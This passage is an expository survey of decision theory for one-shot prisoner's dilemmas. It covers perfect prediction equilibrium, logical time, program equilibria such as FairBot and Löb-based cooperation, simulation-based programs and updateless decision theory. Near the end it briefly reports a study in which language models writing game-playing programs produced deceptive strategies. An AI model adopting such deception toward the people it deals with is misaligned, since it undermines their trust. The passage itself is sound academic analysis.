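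Fourny and colleagues instead ask which outcome both players could have known from the start. If they had known that Mary would take the 2, Peter would have stopped, and she would never have had the chance. The prediction would prevent the outcome from happening, so this outcome cannot be the foreseen one. Peter then compares the 0 he gets by stopping with the 1 he gets if Mary cooperates, and he trusts her. Mary cooperates on her turn, because if she had been going to take the 2, Peter would have foreseen it and stopped.

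Fourny and colleagues call their general method the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. It uses two rules, applied from the first move forward. First, an outcome is impossible if a player who foresaw it would leave the path towards it for a move that guarantees something better. Second, a player makes a move once every outcome still possible after it is better for that player than every outcome still possible after the other moves. They prove that every finite game without chance moves or ties has exactly one such equilibrium, and that it is Pareto optimal. The outcomes in games shaped like Peter and Mary's can be ranked in 18 ways, and in 15 of them the method gives the same result as backward induction.

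They do not work through this form of the prisoner's dilemma, but their rules apply to it. Suppose Ann answers first and Ben sees her answer. She will get 2 or 0 if she cooperates and 3 or 1 if she defects.

1. She would not cooperate if she foresaw getting 0, because defecting guarantees at least 1. This removes the outcome in which only Ben defects.
2. Cooperating now guarantees her 2, so she would not defect if she foresaw getting 1. This removes mutual defection.
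3. The only outcome left after she defects gives her 3, which is better than 2. So she defects and Ben cooperates.

Ann gets 3 and Ben gets 0. Ben can see that she has defected, and he could get 1 by defecting too. According to the theory he must not, because if he had been going to defect, she would have foreseen it and cooperated. This advice is very hard to accept. The outcome is Pareto optimal, as the theorem requires, since any change that helps Ben hurts Ann. The same players with the same payoffs get 2 each when neither can see the other's choice. So in these theories informational priority makes a large difference, and it hurts the player who has the information.

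Fourny acknowledges that his two equilibria can differ. The payoff table doesn't show that in a sequential game, one player's move determines which choices the other gets to make. Ben cannot respond to Ann's defection unless she defects, and the whole argument for his accepting a payoff of 0 depends on this.

### Whether the theory assumes what it needs

The obvious objection is that Fourny assumes the point in dispute. Fourny's players cooperate because the theory stipulates that Ann's choice would have been different if the other player had chosen differently. A causal reasoner rejects that assumption and therefore defects.

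Fourny replies that the other side makes a stipulation too. Newcomb's problem describes a predictor that has always been right, but does not specify what it would have predicted if the player had chosen differently. Two-boxers suppose that the prediction would have been the same, and one-boxers suppose that it would still have been correct. Each then chooses what is best given that supposition. Fourny cites David Wolpert and Gregory Benford, who showed that the two lines of reasoning correspond to incompatible probability models, both consistent with the usual statement of the problem.

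This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the predictor's record is enough to decide between the two suppositions, because both fit any record of correct predictions. It is weaker when we are also told how the predictor works. If it studied the player on Monday and will learn nothing more, a causal reasoner can say that this decides between them, since a different choice on Tuesday would not have changed Monday's evidence. Fourny suggests that the player may be unable to tell whether he is the real player or a simulation run by the predictor. That would give him a reason to take one box, but a causal one, because a simulated choice helps cause the prediction.

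The reply also limits what Ben can learn from the theory. If the description of a case leaves the counterfactual open, neither choice is the only rational one. Fourny and colleagues accept this, and hold that one-boxers and two-boxers are both rational but make different assumptions. Their theorems therefore show what players will do if they would have predicted each other correctly whatever they chose. Ben still has to find out whether he and Ann are such players.

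Fourny and colleagues say that players reach the equilibrium as long as they believe in perfect prediction, even if it is not real. Fourny thinks this describes some honest people, who feel that others can read their intentions and so do not try to cheat. The belief may well explain why such people cooperate, but if it is false, it does not make cooperating a good choice. It is also risky if only one player holds it. If Ben cooperates because he believes that Ann foresees his choice, and Ann reasons by dominance, he gets 0 and she gets 3. Fourny also suggests that players who do not hold the belief could sign a contract to act as if they did. That would work, but a binding contract changes the payoffs, so the players would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

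The assumption is easiest to defend when the players can inspect each other's reasoning. Fourny expects it to suit machines that know one another's code better than it suits people. But he notes that even when one program can read the other, the other might not have been readable, or might not have responded in the same way, if the first had been different.

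## Logical time and programs that read each other

If Ann and Ben can inspect each other's reasoning, each can try to base a choice on what the other will do. Each would then have to decide after the other, which is impossible in ordinary time. Some decision theorists describe such cases with an informal notion called logical time, in which a computation comes later than the computations its result depends on. Game theorists have studied an exact version of the problem, in which the players submit computer programs that read each other's source code. Such programs can respond to each other and cooperate, even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

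### Earlier and later computations

A chess player is choosing her twelfth move and considers moving her bishop. She plays the game out in her head, finds that she would lose on move 17, and moves a knight instead. The imagined game never takes place on the board, but her actual move depends on how it would go. The imagined game, including its move 17, is therefore logically earlier than her actual twelfth move.

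A prediction also comes later in logical time than what it depends on. If Ann predicts Ben's choice on Monday by working through his reasoning, her prediction depends on where that reasoning leads, so it is logically later than the reasoning, even though Ben won't go through it himself until Tuesday. If she instead predicts his choice because she has noticed that people with his manner usually cooperate, the regularity connecting manner and choice is logically earlier than her prediction.

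To predict someone, on this picture, is to try to be later than they are. If Ann and Ben both try to predict each other, they compete for the later position. They may not want to win. In the game of chicken, suppose one driver settles on going straight without considering the other. If the other driver works this out, she does best to swerve, so she gets 1 and he gets 3. The advantage goes to the logically earlier driver. (If both drivers try to be earlier, they crash.)

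*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* distinguishes a Nash equilibrium from a real loop, in which each player uses information about the other's choice to make their own. A Nash equilibrium requires only that each strategy be a best reply to the other, although this makes each player seem to come after the other.

### Treating one game as many

If logical time is a good guide, even a one-shot game is in a sense repeated. A player usually forecasts a decision problem by looking at similar problems small enough to work through. These include the same game between the same players with less time to think, so the player can use the results of those smaller games as a history.

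Suppose Ann and Ben each have a minute to think. Ben can ask what they would both have done with only fifty seconds, their fifty-second versions could have asked the same about forty seconds, and so on down to ten. Suppose also that both play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous choice. Their ten-second versions cooperate. Each twenty-second version copies the other's ten-second version, so both cooperate again, and the pattern continues up to the full minute. If Ann would defect at thirty seconds, Ben's forty-second version would defect in return. Ann therefore has a reason not to think in a way that would lead her to defect, even though the real game happens only once.

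The argument has a gap because Ben can examine only the smaller versions of the game, so Ann could cooperate in all of those and defect in the real one. In an ordinary repeated game with a known last round, players have the same reason to defect in that round, and backward induction then leads them to defect in every earlier round too. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation only if players cannot tell that their round is the last. Likewise, the argument here works only if Ann is unsure whether her minute of thought is the real game or one of the smaller versions examined by a Ben who thinks for longer.

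Even without this gap, repetition would not single out cooperation. According to the folk theorem for repeated games, if the players care enough about future rounds, almost any outcome that gives each player more than they can guarantee alone can occur in equilibrium. In Ann and Ben's game each can guarantee 1, and both defecting in every round is also an equilibrium. A player in a repeated game also has to learn how the other behaves while trying to teach them to behave better, and nobody has a good general account of how to combine the two aims. Repeating the repeated game doesn't help, because that just makes a longer repeated game.

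The players may not share an ordering either. Ann might learn from versions of the game with less time to think, and Ben from versions with lower stakes. Ben would then copy a round that Ann never considered, so his threat to respond to it would not influence her. The players may have no incentive to adopt each other's ordering, and may have no way to find out what it is.

The people who introduced logical time meant it as an aid to intuition and did not want it taken too seriously. They accept that it adds nothing formally to an account of logical dependence, since anyone who knew which facts depend on which could work out the order from that. Functional decision theory lacks a satisfactory account of such dependence.

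### The order of proofs

One way to make logical time more definite is to imagine a machine that proves every theorem of some logical system, starting with the shortest proofs. A statement's logical time is when the machine proves it. When Ben considers a choice, he treats everything with a shorter proof than his choice as settled, and lets statements with longer proofs vary.

This order can mislead Ben if Ann uses a stronger logic than he does. Extra axioms often make proofs shorter. Suppose the shortest proof of what Ben will do has 5,000 characters in his system, but Ann's system has a proof with 800. Her program finds it and prints a prediction. Ben's system can verify what her program prints by following its short calculation, so the prediction has a short proof and counts as early. But his system can't show that Ann's extra axioms are true, so it can't show that her prediction must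 agree with his choice. He concludes that the prediction is fixed and he can't influence it. In Newcomb's problem he would take both boxes and find the opaque one empty, while players who act as if they control the prediction do better.

This model therefore has two dimensions, the length of a proof and the strength of the logic, and a player can be later in one and earlier in the other. A method called logical induction roughly merges them. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it spends more time computing. Because it eventually learns to predict what stronger logics would prove, extra strength amounts to extra computing time.

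Mutual prediction is still possible in the merged order. If an agent settles into a regular pattern of choices, a predictor with much less computing power can learn the pattern and forecast the agent's choices. The forecast can be wrong, though, because the predictor hasn't run the agent's computation. The later agent always adds a little information, so the two computations never depend on each other perfectly.

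Accurate forecasts do not guarantee cooperation. Agents that choose by logical induction and consider only the payoff of the current decision roughly converge on correlated equilibria, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

### Choosing a program instead of an act

In a program game, Ann and Ben each submit a program. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the usual payoffs. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium between programs, which is a pair of programs where neither player could get more by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. When Ben changes his program, Ann's stays the same, but it reads his new one and may return a different answer.

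The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If Ben submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1. This equilibrium requires exact copies, so two CliqueBots defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

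In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate without being copies of each other. Their FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

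The outcome is harder to see when Ann and Ben both submit FairBot. Each program waits for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it looks as if both searches will fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

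### Cooperation by proof

In fact both programs cooperate. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "there is a proof of P", and PA ⊢ P for "Peano arithmetic proves P", where Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Löb's theorem is:

If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

In words, if arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. This is surprising because one would expect arithmetic to prove the conditional for every P, whether or not P is provable. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. If arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could prove the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, arithmetic would have proved a falsehood.

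Let A be the statement that Ann's program cooperates with Ben's, and B the statement that Ben's cooperates with Ann's. The sign ∧ means "and". Arithmetic can prove every line of this derivation, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | Ann's program cooperates if there is a proof that Ben's does |
| 2 | □A → B | Ben's program follows the same rule |
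| 3 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | Combine lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of both statements yields a proof of each |
| 5 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | Combine lines 4 and 3 |
| 6 | A ∧ B | Apply Löb's theorem to line 5 |

Since there is a proof that both programs cooperate, both searches succeed and both cooperate. If the programs are exact copies, A and B are the same statement, and the argument needs only one application of the theorem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents this shorter version. The longer version also covers FairBots written by different authors in different programming languages.

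The proof of Löb's theorem shows how the programs avoid the regress. It uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". Logicians can construct such sentences in arithmetic.

1. L → (□L → P), because that is what L means.
2. □L → (□□L → □P). Line 1 is provable, so anyone with a proof of L could combine the two proofs.
3. □L → □□L, because arithmetic can check any given proof and so prove that it exists.
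4. □L → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □P → P, which is the assumption of the theorem.
6. □L → P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. L, because line 6 is exactly what L claims.
8. □L, because lines 1 to 7 are a proof of L.
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

So Ann's program needs only a finite proof about what such searches would lead to. It does not have to follow Ben's search, which follows hers, and so on without end.

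Neither answer comes first in the order of proofs. Line 6 establishes A and B together, and both follow from the text of the two programs. Ann's and Ben's programs do not each have to be later than the other, as two mutual predictors seemed to.

A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. If Ben submits a program that cooperates with Ann's FairBot, he gets at most 2. If he submits one that defects, Ann's FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so he gets 1.

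No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch therefore limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length. Two such programs defect against each other if k is too small and cooperate if it is large enough. The programs can have different limits and different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since formalized the theory of such limited programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

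### What a program looks for

The derivation depends on FairBot searching for a proof of cooperation. *In Strategic Time* considers the reverse program, RaifBot, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. A programmer might choose it to give other programs the benefit of the doubt. But if P is the statement that RaifBot defects against itself, then □P → P, and Löb's theorem implies that it does defect. Cooperation and defection can both be self-fulfilling, and each program, when playing against itself, produces the outcome it tries to prove. The theorem therefore doesn't favour cooperation as the more rational outcome.

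FairBot also scores less than it could against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. It cooperates and gets 2, when defecting would have given it 3. Barasz and colleagues think that rational players should defect here, because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without deserving anything in return. In their example, someone with a cold could describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something deadlier. The patient has no reason to cooperate in return by spreading the virus.

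They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. The second proof needs an extra axiom stating that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic cannot prove about itself. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable, including that DefectBot cooperates.

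These are Ben's payoffs when he and Ann choose among the four programs:

| Ben's program | Ann: CooperateBot | Ann: DefectBot | Ann: FairBot | Ann: PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ben never does better with another of these programs than with PrudentBot, but this depends on the short list. For any program X, someone could write a program that cooperates with everything except X, so no program does best against every possible opponent.

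The folk theorem also applies to program equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that they can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them to. Suppose Ann's program always cooperates and Ben's cooperates with probability 0.6, but each defects if the other player submits a different program. Ben's expected payoff is 2.4 and Ann's is 1.2. Neither can gain by deviating, because a player who deviates gets at most 1. Since there are many such equilibria, players who can read each other's code still have to agree on one.

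### Programs that simulate each other

Proofs about a complicated program can be hard or impossible to find. A program could instead run its opponent and copy the result. But if both programs do this, Ann's runs Ben's, which runs Ann's again, and so on, and neither returns an answer. No counterpart of Löb's theorem gets around this, because a simulation has to go through every step.

Caspar Oesterheld found a simple remedy in 2019. With some small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies that program's move. If both players submit this program, each simulation has probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. When ε is 0.1, there are nine simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one before copies it, and so on back to the first,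 so both programs are certain to cooperate.

To see whether Ben could gain by deviating, suppose he submits a program that defects with probability d. Ann's program then defects with probability (1 − ε)d. Defecting adds 1 to Ben's payoff and Ann's cooperation adds 2, so he expects

2(1 − (1 − ε)d) + d = 2 − (1 − 2ε)d.

Ben cannot gain by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/2. This is the familiar condition that Ann's probability of cooperating must be at least 1/2 higher if Ben cooperates than if he defects. When ε is 0.1, a program that always defects gets 1.2 instead of 2. The remedy leaves Ann worse off against such a program, though. She cooperates a tenth of the time and gets 0.9, whereas she would have got 1 with FairBot.

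Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that the simulating program and FairBot also cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates. The simulating program then cooperates too, whether it stops immediately or copies FairBot's move. Its cooperation therefore follows from the existence of a proof that it cooperates, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. PrudentBot also cooperates with them if it accepts opponents that defect against DefectBot with high probability rather than with certainty. CliqueBot defects against all of them.

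The remedy also fills the gap in the argument that a single game is repeated. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, interpret the chain of simulations as a repeated game. A program that stops immediately is in the first round, and every other program has access to what happened in the round before. A simulated program has no information about how many rounds follow its own, or whether any do, so it cannot defect only in the real game, as Ann could at the top of the ladder.

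### More than two players

Oesterheld's program may never halt when there are three players and each has to simulate both of the others. Every simulation then starts two more unless it stops at once, and the chance of stopping, ε, is too small to keep the number from growing. When ε is 0.1, Cooper and colleagues' bound implies that the programs halt with probability at most 1/9. Simulating one other player at random is enough in some games, but not in those where the players need to know who defected first.

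Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw its time step before it simulates anything. A program at step 1 acts immediately. A program at a later step simulates all the others, but controls their random inputs so that they draw earlier steps. Every chain of simulations therefore ends at step 1. Programs that store their results also avoid repeating the same simulation.

The results depend on whether the programs share a source of randomness, such as a public series of dice rolls. If they do, simulation can support any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their choices, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could hold them to. Without shared randomness, simulation cannot support all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

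Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If the first pirate defects, she gets 14, unless both others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. So the other two can deter her only if both notice her defection in the same game. Without shared randomness, she can defect only when her time step is late, and another pirate notices only if his is later still. The second pirate can defect in the same way. Deterring both the first and second pirates would usually require each to be at a later step than the other, which is impossible. Their theorem thus shows that competition to be later in logical time limits what simulation can achieve.

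This does not affect mutual cooperation between Ann and Ben. Cooper and colleagues prove that separate dice are enough in games where each player's payoff is a sum of amounts, one for each player's act. Ann and Ben's game is of this kind because each player gains a fixed amount by defecting and another fixed amount if the other player cooperates.

### Whether this is acausal cooperation

Critch thinks that FairBot poses a problem for causal decision theory. Suppose Ann's and Ben's FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, or Ann's prints on Monday and Ben's on Tuesday. Ann's program has found its proof before Ben's prints anything, so Ben's output has no effect on hers. Causally, it seems that Ben's program should print "defect" and earn him 3. Critch answers that this outcome is logically incoherent. No program can defect against a FairBot that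 cooperates with it, because if it did, FairBot would have had no true proof to find.

A causal reasoner can accept all of this and still submit FairBot. Ben chooses his program before either program runs, and Ann's program reads his, so his choice causally influences her program's answer. If she has submitted FairBot, he gets 2 by submitting FairBot too and 1 by submitting DefectBot.

The theories conflict only over what Ben's program should do once it is running. If an electrical fault changed the word on his screen to "defect", Ann's answer would stay the same and he would get 3. If his program's text led to a different answer, Ann's answer might change too. The same disagreement arose over the two alarm clocks. A causal reasoner compares the program's choice to the fault, while a functional reasoner compares it to the change in the text. The theorems don't establish which comparison is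 right, because they concern programs that do exactly what their text determines.

Programs that read each other show that mutual dependence need not be circular, which removes one objection to it. Ann's answer can depend on facts about Ben's program while his depends on facts about hers, and both programs still finish. The only causal basis for this dependence is an ordinary exchange of files, which addresses Spohn's worry that it looked like causal nonsense. FairBot also avoids impossible suppositions, since it never evaluates what would happen if its own answer were different.

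A program by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell comes closer to Ben's own reasoning. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate", and Oesterheld reports that two copies of it cooperate. A logical "if" of this kind is automatically true when its first part is false, so if the program could prove that it would defect, it could also prove the conditional and would then cooperate. In a proof system that proves only truths, it can therefore never prove that it will defect. Its reasoning is safe because it cannot rule out cooperation before it decides.

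### What the players must be able to read

All these results assume that each program receives the code that the other player will actually run. If Ann could show Ben a copy of FairBot and then run DefectBot, his program would cooperate and she would get 3. The programs must also be able to use that code. FairBot needs proofs, and Cooper and colleagues point out that these may be infeasible to find when the opponent is something like a large neural network. Simulation works on programs that nobody understands, but the simulator must be able to run them, and in the later designs it must also control their random inputs.

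For cooperation to be an equilibrium, each player's program must also be able to read the other's and respond if it defects. Suppose Ben's program can read Ann's but hers cannot read his. She might cooperate in the hope that he has submitted FairBot, but he would then do better with DefectBot, because her program could not respond to the change.

Most players know something about each other but much less than the full source code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. The result is a program game if the distribution always identifies the opponent exactly, and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma if it gives no information about the opponent. In their experiments with cases in between, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful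 programs spread through a population. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs and found deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones.

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet". They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the set-up, followed by the enormous computations it might require. They see only the slightest analogy between reading code and the way people can sometimes read each other's intentions. Ann and Ben, in their separate rooms, have less access to each other than people who can read each other's intentions. If Ben cooperates because he thinks of himself and Ann as two FairBots, he is relying on a proof about her that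 he does not have.

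## Cases on which the positions disagree

The main positions often imply the same choice for Ben for different reasons, so the cases where they differ are the most informative. The table below covers five such cases. The "updateless" column covers updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses a complete policy as if it had not yet received any information, and the version of functional decision theory that returns a policy. The last row uses the game of chicken, where the advantage of committing first is easiest to see.

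| How Ann's choice stands to Ben's | Causal | Evidential | Updateless | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She chose earlier, and he has not seen her choice | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| She will choose later, without seeing his choice | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| She chose earlier, and he sees that she cooperated | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | She would not have cooperated |
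| She predicts him, and he has the computing power to work out her prediction | Defect | Defect | Cooperate, if he settles his policy before working it out | Not covered |
| Each tries to be the one whom the other predicts (chicken) | Swerve on learning that she has committed herself | Swerve on learning that she has committed herself | Keep to the policy he settled on | No equilibrium |

### Choices that Ben cannot see

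In the first two rows, a causal reasoner defects, and the others cooperate if Ann's choice depends closely enough on Ben's in the sense their theory requires. None of the four positions takes the date into account, so each gives the same verdict whether Ann wrote her answer on Monday or will write it on Wednesday. None of them supports Ben if he defects because Ann has already decided but would cooperate if she had yet to decide.

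News about the order could matter indirectly, by making the players less alike. If hearing that Ann went first lowered Ben's match probability from 0.9 to 0.7, below the threshold of 3/4, an evidential reasoner would defect. Any other news that lowered it to 0.7 would have the same effect.

Timing matters to a causal reasoner that can bind itself in advance. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine a program that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. It can rewrite itself once before the copying and once after. Before the copying, a causal reasoner rewrites itself to cooperate, because the change will carry over to the copy and bring a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, it leaves itself unchanged after the copying and defects, because each copy can then change only itself.

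### Answering a choice that Ben has seen

Now suppose Ann moves first and the guard shows Ben her answer. Before answering, she predicts how he would respond if she cooperated. Her prediction is correct with probability q, whichever plan he follows, and she cooperates only if she expects him to cooperate in return. Ben has the same four plans as before.

| Ben's plan | If Ann predicts correctly | If Ann predicts wrongly | Expected payoff | When q = 0.9 |
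|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Ann | 2 | 1 | 1 + q | 1.9 |
| Cooperate regardless | 2 | 0 | 2q | 1.8 |
| Defect regardless | 1 | 3 | 3 − 2q | 1.2 |
| Do the opposite of Ann | 0 | 3 | 3 − 3q | 0.3 |

Copying is better than always defecting when 1 + q > 3 − 2q, or q > 2/3. This threshold is lower than the 3/4 for unseen choices because, if Ann wrongly expects Ben to defect and so defects herself, he sees this and defects too, getting 1 instead of the 0 he would have got by cooperating without looking.

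Ann's rule also serves her own interests. Suppose she has predicted that Ben will copy her, and thinks she is right with probability r. Cooperating gets her 2 if she is right and 0 if he always defects, so its expected payoff is 2r. Defecting gets her 1 in either case, so she does better by cooperating when r is more than 1/2.

The threshold of 2/3 assumes that Ann is equally good at recognising both policies. If she cooperates with probability a when Ben copies and b when he always defects, his average payoff is 1 + a for copying and 1 + 2b for defecting, so copying is better only when a is more than twice b. Suppose she cooperates with 95 percent of copiers but also with half of the defectors. If the two types are equally common, she is right 72.5 percent of the time, which is above the threshold, yet defectors average 2 and copiers 1.95. Ben therefore needs to know how often she cooperates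 with defectors, as well as how often she is right overall.

Suppose q is 0.9, and on Tuesday Ben sees that Ann has cooperated. If he reasons causally or evidentially, he defects, because nothing he does can now make it less likely that she cooperated. Before seeing her answer, he would have preferred the policy of copying it, but he doesn't keep to that policy. Ann can usually predict this, so players who reason in these ways rarely see her cooperate.

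Imagine 100 players who copy Ann and 100 who always defect.

| | See Ann cooperate | See Ann defect | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who copy | 90, who get 2 each | 10, who get 1 each | 1.9 |
| Players who always defect | 10, who get 3 each | 90, who get 1 each | 1.2 |

Copiers do better on average, but among the players who see Ann cooperate, defectors do better. Erica, who defended the evidential view in *Riches and Rationality*, said that the argument from winnings is fair only between people with the same evidence. By that standard, Ben should consider only the winnings of players who saw what he saw, so he should defect. An updateless reasoner compares the overall averages because Ben's policy affects how likely he is to see Ann cooperate.

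The theory of perfect prediction doesn't settle what Ben should do here. Under its rules for games played in sequence, Ann would defect and Ben would cooperate, so he would never see her cooperate, and Fourny and colleagues make no assumptions about positions that the players do not reach. Still, they treat the past much as the updateless reasoner does. They compare their later player to a firm that sets its output knowing that a rival will react to it, except that here the rival moves earlier and reacts to a forecast. But their players look for a single outcome that everyone could have foreseen, while an updateless player chooses a response to each thing he might see.

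### Choosing as if before the observation

Dai (2009) first set out updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai describes an agent as an algorithm that takes its memories and observations as input and returns an output, and the world as a larger program that runs this algorithm. The agent works out how the larger program would run if the algorithm returned each possible output on that input, and chooses the output whose results it prefers. As in functional decision theory, these results include the effects of any other computation that must give the same output.

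An ordinary reasoner discards the possibilities that an observation rules out, then makes the best choice given those that remain. Dai's agent uses the observation only to identify which output it is choosing. Possibilities that conflict with the observation keep their original weight, and they still affect the choice if what happens in them depends on the agent's output.

Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts the player would have paid on heads. Suppose the player starts with $100. A player who would refuse ends up with $100 either way, while one who would pay ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. Dai's agent therefore pays even after seeing heads. According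 to the LessWrong entry *updateless decision theory*, causal and evidential reasoners refuse at that point, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Ben's input on Tuesday is "Ann cooperated". His output for that input determines what he writes and also affects how likely Ann was to cooperate, since she was predicting that same output. Counting both effects, he values copying at 1.9 and defecting at 1.2, so he copies her.

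Policies can matter even when nobody predicts anything. In a game from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a player draws a high or low card, may show it to her opponent, and loses more money the more confident her opponent is that the card is high. Once she has drawn a low card, she would lose less by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, her opponent can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses 50 cents a game on average. An updateless player keeps a low card hidden, because never showing a card reduces the average loss to 25 cents.

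### Whether the policy ignores what Ben knows

The policy of copying Ann has a better average payoff because it makes her less likely to defect, but Ben has already seen her cooperate. If he copies her, he seems to be giving up 1 for the sake of possibilities he has ruled out. Schwarz makes the same judgement about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He thinks it rational to take both boxes because doing so guarantees $1,000 more, even though nearly all players who take one box leave with $1,000,000 and most who take both leave with $1,000.

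An updateless reasoner first answers that the policy does use Ben's knowledge, because he defects if he sees Ann defect. Dai makes the same point with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls without replacement, and before each draw the agent gives the probability that the ball will be red. Under the best policy, the agent gives 1/2 for the first ball and 4/9 for the second if the first was red, just as it would by ordinary updating.

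This answers the charge that the theory throws information away, but Ben still has to explain why he should give up 1 now. Soares and Fallenstein say that an updateless agent acts as if it cannot tell whether it is making a real observation or only part of someone's prediction. Ann has to work out what Ben would do on seeing her cooperate, and the reasoning she considers is the same in either case. If she really did run a copy of him, he might be that copy, which would give even a causal reasoner a motive to cooperate. If she used a shorter method, he knows that he is the real Ben, and thinking as if he could not tell only helps him follow the policy.

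They also argue that someone who chooses among policies can never do worse than an ordinary reasoner. One available policy is to act on observations in the ordinary way, so the person choosing among policies has all the ordinary reasoner's options and some others. This is correct if we judge the policies from a time before Ann's answer. But Schwarz can agree with the updateless reasoner about which policy was worth having and still deny that this gives Ben a reason to follow it on Tuesday.

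The undated post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the matter as cooperation with one's past self rather than as decision theory. If Ben intended on Sunday to copy Ann, defecting on Tuesday would let down his earlier self, even if it gave him a higher payoff. This makes the advice to cooperate easier to accept, but gives up the claim that cooperating is in Ben's interest on Tuesday.

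Ben might hope to adopt the policy and abandon it at the last moment. Fox, in *Acausal Trade*, replies that a sufficiently intelligent partner would predict this too. A plan to copy Ann until she has cooperated and then defect is a plan to defect, so it is worth 3 − 2q. This reply works when Ben is choosing his plan, but not once Ann has made a mistake and he can see it.

A causal reasoner could get the benefit of the policy by binding himself early enough. If q is 0.9 and Ann starts studying him on Monday, he would give up as much as 0.7 on Sunday to have the guard hold him to copying. If she formed her impression of him on Saturday, he would refuse to be bound even if he had to give up nothing, because he can no longer affect the probability y that she cooperates, and copying is worth 1 + y while defecting is worth 1 + 2y.

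Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to make the same point. A researcher can release a virus that will cost a program $150 million unless the program pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the program will pay. If the researcher bases this prediction on a copy of the program's original code, a causal reasoner that later gets a chance to make itself refuse all such demands will not use that chance, because it treats the copy's behaviour as fixed. An updateless reasoner refuses to pay whether the researcher copied its code before or after that chance, so the researcher never releases the virus.

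*Embedded Agency* identifies a more serious difficulty, which is that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. Ben may never have thought about the prisoner's dilemma before the police arrested him. He can ask what policy he would have chosen, but the answer depends on what he imagines his earlier self knew. An earlier self who had not yet discovered that Ann predicts people well might have chosen to defect, unless the policy allowed for such a discovery.

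### A predictor that Ben can out-think

Ben could also learn Ann's choice by calculation. Suppose neither sees the other's choice, but Ann runs a quick program that predicts Ben's, and she cooperates only if it predicts that he will. Ben has far more computing power and uses it to work out the program's prediction before he chooses.

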